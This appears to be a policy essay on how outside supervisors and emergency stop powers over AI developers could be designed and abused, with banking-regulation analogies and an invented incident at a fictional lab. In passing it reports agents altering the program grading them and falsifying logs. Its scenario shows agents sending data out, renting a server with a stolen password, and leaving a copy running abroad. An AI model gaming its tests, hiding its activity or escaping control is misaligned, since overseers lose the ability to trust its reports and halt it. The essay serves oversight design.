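A shortage of expertise is probably the most immediate obstacle. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory because they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, the researchers acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

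Money could solve part of this. Twenty supervisors at each of six companies would cost $120 million a year even at $1 million each, a tiny fraction of what the companies spend on computing. But few people are qualified, and most of them already work for a laboratory or an evaluator. A supervisory service might begin by hiring METR's best staff, which would leave the public with one good organization checking the companies instead of two.

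Even an honest, discreet and skilled supervisor can stop being an independent check for the public if she helps make the decisions she is supposed to review. Suppose she sits in Northmoor's design meetings for six months and suggests a filter, which the engineers adopt. If the filter fails its tests, she has to condemn her own idea. If she says nothing and the model causes harm, the company can point out that she took part in the decision.

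After Enron, Congress barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, for much the same reason. A similar rule for AI would let a supervisor ask questions and refuse permission but not propose designs. Under that rule, Goodfire should not count as an independent check on OpenAI's models, because its job there includes helping to improve their alignment. The rule would waste some good advice. A supervisor who knew how to fix a fault could only describe it and wait for the engineers to find the solution, unless a colleague with no part in the decision could pass on the fix.

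Finally, a developer can leave a contract, and it has the most reason to leave when the contract stops it from doing something profitable. Suppose Northmoor would gain $300 million by launching before its rival, but its supervisor orders a three-month delay. If Northmoor can cancel at once by paying $100 million, it will cancel and launch. If the contract requires six months' notice and the supervisor keeps her powers during that time, cancelling gains it nothing. The company might still break the contract and argue about damages later, or move the work to a subsidiary that never signed.

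Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract will bind only willing laboratories, even if investors, insurers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of doing business. They see the contract as a way to train supervisors and settle procedures while legislators write a law. That is a good reason to start with a contract, provided that legislators do not conclude from the laboratories' cooperation that a law is no longer needed.

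## How can an override be designed to be used when needed and not abused?

A supervisor with full access to an AI developer and the legal power to stop it could still ignore an alarm for a month, or shut the developer down because a minister dislikes its chief executive. Some rules reduce one of these risks but increase the other. A penalty for inaction, for example, would make a timid supervisor more willing to act but would also give a hostile one an excuse to intervene. A few rules, such as requiring supervisors to write down their reasons, help with both risks.

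### When nobody answers

Suppose Northmoor sends its supervisor 50 notices a year, each describing a step it wants to take, and one of those steps is dangerous. She would spot the danger if she read the notice, but she fails to answer one notice in ten. If silence means consent, the dangerous step goes ahead unread one year in ten. If it causes a loss of 100 each time, the average loss is 10 a year.

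If silence counts as refusal, about five harmless steps stall each year. If somebody clears the backlog within a fortnight, each delay causes a loss of 0.5, or about 2.5 a year in total. If the steps stall for months, each causes a loss of 5, or about 25 a year. Refusal is therefore the better default only if an unanswered notice soon passes to a deputy. It is most useful for steps nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

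A company can also set its own AI agents to stop by default. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date on which it stops unless someone renews it. Busy staff may renew every agent by habit, which would weaken this safeguard.

### Triggers written in advance

An official under pressure can find reasons to wait, so lawmakers sometimes decide beforehand what will force her to act. American bank regulators, for example, let many failing banks stay open in the 1980s. GAO's *Bank Supervision* examined 72 cases and concluded in 1991 that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of them. GAO recommended "tripwires", meaning specific unsafe practices that would require a forceful response.

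In December 1991 Congress created prompt corrective action, but it tied most of the compulsory steps to a bank's capital, which absorbs losses. The table gives the main thresholds as of 2011. The risk-based ratio gives riskier loans more weight, while the leverage ratio compares capital with all assets. A third ratio works in the same way, and missing the threshold for any one of the three puts a bank in a lower category. The current rule, the OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), changed some of the figures.

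| Category | Risk-based capital | Leverage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Few restrictions |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to raise capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as selling new shares or dismissing a director |
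| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Closure or sale, normally within 90 days |

The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sets the timetable. An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit its plan, and the regulator generally has 60 days to rule on it. Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes the bank over and closes or sells it.

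The regulator may take a different action only if the federal deposit insurer agrees and the regulator records why that action would work better. This decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank is still in this state after about nine months, the regulator must appoint a receiver, with a narrow exception for banks that are recovering. Officials therefore have to keep justifying any delay in writing, but can close the bank simply by following the timetable.

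The system did not noticeably reduce losses in the financial crisis. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money. The median loss was 28% of the bank's assets, compared with 29% for the 25 banks that failed without first falling into those categories. After adjusting for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated the benefit at 1 to 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

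*Fixing prompt corrective action* is harsher, claiming that average loss rates on failed banks were higher after the 1991 law than before it. But the two periods had different crises, so this is weak evidence that the law made things worse. Regulators told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and neither comparison counts the banks that stayed healthy because they did this.

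Regulators, who were defending their own tool, also said that the 90-day limit helped state officials close banks despite strong pressure to wait. But Patrick Parkinson, then head of supervision at the Federal Reserve, conceded that the tool was "not effective in preventing cost" to the fund, according to American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels*. He still valued it as a way to get hopeless banks closed on time.

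Prompt corrective action probably shortened the last stage of delay more than the earlier ones. Most of the failed banks GAO checked had been on a regulator's watch list, typically for 631 days before they failed. Yet in a group of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days.

The main weakness was that a bank's capital falls only when it records its losses, after its loans have gone bad. At the end of 2007, when almost none of these banks had failed, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1% at healthy ones. Nearly half of the banks that failed after crossing a threshold did so within two quarters of crossing it.

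The trigger also depended on the people it was meant to control. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that strict supervisors made banks recognise more losses, which lowered their reported capital and led to earlier closure. Closure then cost the insurer less, though lending could shrink. A lenient supervisor could keep a bank above the threshold by not asking about its loans. Similarly, a trigger based on the number of serious test failures at Northmoor would depend on whoever decides which failures are serious.

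An earlier trigger brings more false alarms. In GAO's model, a one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's share of bad loans raised its chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. A rule that closed every bank with a 7.8% risk would close about 12 that would have survived the year for each one that would have failed. Sending examiners to those banks might still be worthwhile. The response to early, unreliable signs should be mild, with drastic steps saved for stronger evidence unless the harm would be irreversible.

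Congress let bank regulators set standards for management and other matters besides capital, but the regulators made little use of this power. GAO later found that the Federal Reserve had no such enforceable standards for governance and risk management, which may have delayed forceful action against Silicon Valley Bank. The trigger in Anthropic's draft bill, a billion dollars of imminent damage, comes late. Earlier signs of trouble at an AI developer might include a model that switches off its log or a growing list of unexplained test results.

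### Stops that nobody has to order

A stock market circuit breaker stops trading automatically, without an official's decision. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall does so again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. When the breakers halted the market four times in March 2020, no one had to defend the decision, and the same rule applied to every trader.

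China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days in January 2016. A 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On the fourth day, the market was open for less than half an hour. Many observers thought the rule had made the panic worse, because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. A developer nearing a limit on computing power might similarly rush to finish a training run, or split it in two.

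Most judgements about AI are harder than reading a share price, but some events are simple enough to trigger an automatic stop, such as an agent connecting to a server that is not on an approved list. A machine could cut the connection in a second and leave people to decide whether to restore it. However, the model must not be able to interfere with the monitoring. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents in OpenAI's 2026 tests altered the program that was grading them and falsified their own activity logs.

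### Graded steps

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, set out the best-known case for graded powers in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They describe a pyramid of measures that starts with persuasion and rises through warnings and fines to suspending and finally revoking a licence. The regulator escalates if the company resists and steps back down if it cooperates, and most cases should end near the bottom of the pyramid.

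A regulator whose only power is to revoke a licence will seldom use it, because revocation is too harsh for most offences. Companies know this, so the threat doesn't worry them. Smaller penalties are believable, and they work better when a company knows that harsher ones will follow.

At Northmoor, the supervisor might begin with a written question. She could then require an outside test, forbid one risky use of the model, stop all internal use, and, as a last resort, halt the company's other training runs.

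Escalating from persuasion to stronger measures takes time. FINMA took hundreds of lower steps at Credit Suisse and never reached the strongest one, so each step needs a deadline after which the next one follows. In an emergency, the supervisor should reverse the sequence by stopping the model for a few hours and then relaxing the restriction as she learns more. Persuasion also assumes that the company can do what it promises, but even an eager and honest developer may be unable to control its AI agents.

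### Who can start a stop

If several bodies can each stop a model, each may wait for the others, so one named official should have a duty to act. But that official may be ill, asleep or too friendly with the company. There should therefore be a deputy, and other people need a way to pause the model briefly without the official.

Toyota's factories have a cord that any worker can pull to halt the production line, and managers may not punish anyone for pulling it. Giving more people the power to halt work leads to more false alarms. If five people at Northmoor can each halt a release, and each wrongly halts 2% of safe ones, about 10% of safe releases will be wrongly halted. That is tolerable if a halt lasts an afternoon, but extending it should require someone else's agreement.

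Existing rules often do not name an outside holder of the override. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which examines 40 AI laws and agreements, lists no halting provision in either the US executive order of 2026 or the White House Accord. The European AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, but the person who can press it works for the organisation using the system.

### Putting decisions on record

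Rosenbacke and colleagues want a developer to create a record before each major decision takes effect. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. Staff would later add what happened. The supervisor would read everything. The public would see a summary that names the decision-maker but not the challenger, so that a junior employee could object safely. Armed forces could classify the contents but not the fact that a record exists.

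A company could game this by writing down an objection after the decision, when it is too late to change anything, or by choosing a challenger who always agrees in the end. It could also leave out choices made before the release, such as the decision to call Northmoor's four failed tests minor. To make the objections more genuine, Rosenbacke and colleagues would use challengers whose pay does not depend on the launch.

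Counting the decisions that changed after a challenge can also be misleading, because Northmoor could arrange for a friendly colleague to object to plans its managers already meant to change. So the supervisor would have to read some of the records in full and talk to the people involved.

The supervisor should also have to record her reasons for not acting. After any warning above an agreed level, she could have 48 hours to act or write down why she had not. The main risk is that she will order needless stops because she finds them easier to explain, so she should have to justify stops just as fully.

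### Time to build and time to check

A record is of little use if nobody has time to read it before the next model arrives. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish two numbers for every new generation of models. The "time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The "time to check" is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents the team fixed in advance.

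Suppose Northmoor takes 120 days to build one model and 60 to build the next, while checking each one takes 50 days. The margin has shrunk from 70 days to 10, which is a warning sign that checking may be falling behind. It doesn't prove that the second model is dangerous, and nothing special happens when building and checking take the same time.

It is more useful to ask whether the company is training a new model before anyone has resolved the important problems found in the last one, which the proposal calls accumulating review debt. Each developer would publish a rule in advance about what it must finish before taking the next step. For example, Northmoor might promise not to start a new training run while any log deletion remains unexplained.

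The clocks are easy to manipulate. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that a company will start the building clock late. A late start would help the company hide that it had begun a new model before finishing the last review. But it would also make building look faster and the gap look worse, so a company that wanted a flattering comparison would start the clock early, counting months of early experiments.

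The checking clock can be gamed in a different way, because a review gets shorter if it leaves out the hard questions or if the team declares it complete without understanding the model. For these reasons, the supervisor would keep both clocks, record the building stages separately and publish any change in how she counts. An independent body would define a finished review, though even then a long review can be poor.

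### Orders that end, appeals and rehearsals

A stop order that expires automatically protects a company from an official who forgets to lift it or uses it to extract concessions. It also makes officials more willing to act early, since they are committing to, say, three days rather than a year. But the danger may outlast the order, and renewal can become a formality. Because a longer stop does more harm, each renewal should require stronger evidence than the last.

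Appeals have to be just as quick. A bank director dismissed under the U.S. Code has ten days to petition for reinstatement. The agency must hold a hearing within 30 days of the petition and decide within 60 days of the hearing. An appeal can therefore take three months from the petition, which could be most of an AI model's commercial life.

A hearing within two or three days would be fairer, but it would favour whichever side already has the evidence, usually the developer. The judge could therefore rule against the developer on any point where it withholds its logs, and would also need a technical adviser who works for neither the developer nor its rivals.

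An override is of little use if nobody can shut the model down cleanly. A rehearsal could show how long a shutdown takes, whether forgotten copies keep running, and whether hospitals that use the model can manage without it. If the hospitals can manage, a needless stop does less harm, so officials can justify acting on weaker evidence. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies and governments plan emergency procedures together.

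Rehearsals interrupt real work, and customers will complain. The rehearsals may also give false comfort, because a model that cooperates in a drill may behave differently when it has found a way around the controls.

### How officials could abuse the power

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has promised to use export controls and other tools on AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Refusal to cooperate is a bad trigger for a stop, because a company can refuse a request without endangering anyone. Michael has also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon, as Stan reported. He may be able to judge the company's models fairly, but an official whose department is in a dispute with a company should let someone else decide whether to stop it.

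An override is harder to use for political targeting if the law limits its triggers to specified dangers and requires the same test for every comparable model. Opinions should not be grounds for a stop. The Cato Institute warns that the FTC already intends to treat ideological bias in AI as a possible deceptive practice, which could let officials punish companies for speech.

Officials also need to publish their reasons, withholding only dangerous details. Three days after the Fable order, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) described several competing accounts of it. Officials were reportedly alarmed by a jailbreak, but a security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research. A single-source report said that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic could hardly rebut the government's case without knowing which account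 was right. Hoefer adds that a series of such orders can become a set of rules that nobody debated.

An override can also favour a company's rivals. Amazon, which gave a warning before the Fable order, invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. Competitors often understand a model best, so officials should listen to them, repeat their tests independently, and run the same tests on the competitors' own models.

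Exemptions from an override also need careful design. When the Commerce Department partly lifted its controls on Mythos, it exempted "certain trusted partners", according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). A security firm left off the list had to compete without Mythos, the best tool. Published criteria would let any qualified firm apply.

People rarely complain about excessive caution, so after each stop reviewers should estimate what users lost as well as the danger it prevented. The government could also compensate a developer for a stop that was clearly unjustified. The money should come from general taxation, since an agency paying from its own budget would have another reason not to intervene.

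The most serious abuse would be for a government to switch off everyone's models except its own. Mondaq describes the US government as seeking unrestricted use of AI for itself, including in war, while limiting access for businesses and governments abroad. A president with a monopoly on the best models would have a large advantage over courts, journalists and political opponents.

To prevent abuse, the law could let officials stop a model but not take it over or demand concessions for its return. A stop should also apply to the government's own use unless a judge approves an exception. Officials might need one, for instance, to let defenders use a model to repair the flaws it had found. Any exception should be narrow and reported to the legislature, and the power to stop models should expire unless the legislature renews it.

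### What no order can reach

Officials can only stop a model they know about, so Stix and colleagues suggest that developers give selected government agencies a description of a system's abilities, tests and safeguards before using it internally. This relies on developers reporting honestly. Electricity bills and chip purchases may reveal a large training run but not what the model can do, so legal protection for employees who report problems is also important.

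An override is less effective once a model's weights have been published. Officials can ask websites to remove the weights, which will slow casual users but not anyone who already has a copy.

Computing abroad partly limits an override's reach. An American developer can switch off its own servers in Norway if an American judge orders it to, but the judge has no such power over a foreign company, a thief, or a foreign server that an escaped agent has broken into. Governments also leave gaps in their own rules. ChinaTalk describes a loophole for overseas subsidiaries that American officials had to close with an emergency patch.

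Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the end of the Fable controls showed how hard it is to restrict one company when similar abilities are available elsewhere. Anthropic's extra safeguards may explain the reversal just as well. Even so, the availability of similar models affects when a stop is worthwhile. If a missed danger does 100 units of harm and a needless stop does 5, stopping is justified once the chance of danger reaches about 5%. If other models would cause three-quarters of the harm anyway, stopping can prevent only 25 units, and the threshold rises to about 17%.

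### One alarm under two designs

In this invented example, Northmoor uses an unreleased model to write code for its successor. Early on a Saturday, one of the model's agents sends data to an unknown server.

A weak override law lets officials take "necessary measures" against "unacceptable risks" and requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. A strong one names a duty officer, sets triggers and deadlines, and requires rehearsals.

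| Time since the alarm | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (Saturday, 2 a.m.) | A monitor alerts one engineer | The monitor alerts the engineer and the duty officer |
| 30 minutes | She suspects a faulty monitor and lets the agents run | She cannot show that the alert is false, so she has to pause the agents |
| 3 hours | The agents use a stolen password to rent a second server | Managers want to restart. The duty officer finds the stolen password in the logs and stops all use of the model for 72 hours |
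| 7 hours | Nobody is looking | Northmoor completes the shutdown it rehearsed in spring, but a program the agents copied is still running abroad |
| 31 hours (Sunday, 9 a.m.) | A colleague notices odd charges and leaves a note | Northmoor appeals, and both sides send evidence to the judge's adviser |
| 56 hours (Monday, 10 a.m.) | Managers pause one project and ask lawyers whether they must report it | The judge upholds the stop but lets staff study the model on machines with no network connection |
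| 75 hours | The lawyers are still discussing it | The order is about to lapse, so an independent panel extends it for seven days and publishes its reasons |
| Day 6 | Northmoor reports the incident, and three agencies wait for each other | A foreign hosting company switches off the last server |
| Day 9 | A rival telephones a minister, who bars Northmoor from running any model, without reasons or an end date | Outside testers confirm the repair, and the duty officer lifts the order |
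| Day 27 | The minister lifts the order after Northmoor promises his department free computing | Reviewers are comparing the cost of the stop with the danger |
| Day 40 | No one reviews the order | The reviewers publish their findings, including whether the duty officer should have acted before the managers tried to restart |

Under the weak design, the same vague law allows nine days of inaction and then an abusive order. The strong design is also imperfect, since the copied program runs abroad for nearly six days and American officials can only ask for help.

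An override also has to allow for mistakes. Suppose the unknown server belonged to a colleague who had forgotten to register it. The engineer would still have had to pause the agents, and the duty officer might have stopped the model as a precaution. Once the colleague explained, the duty officer could have lifted the order by noon, with about ten hours' work lost. Northmoor would lose less time to forty such stops than to the minister's single 18-day order.
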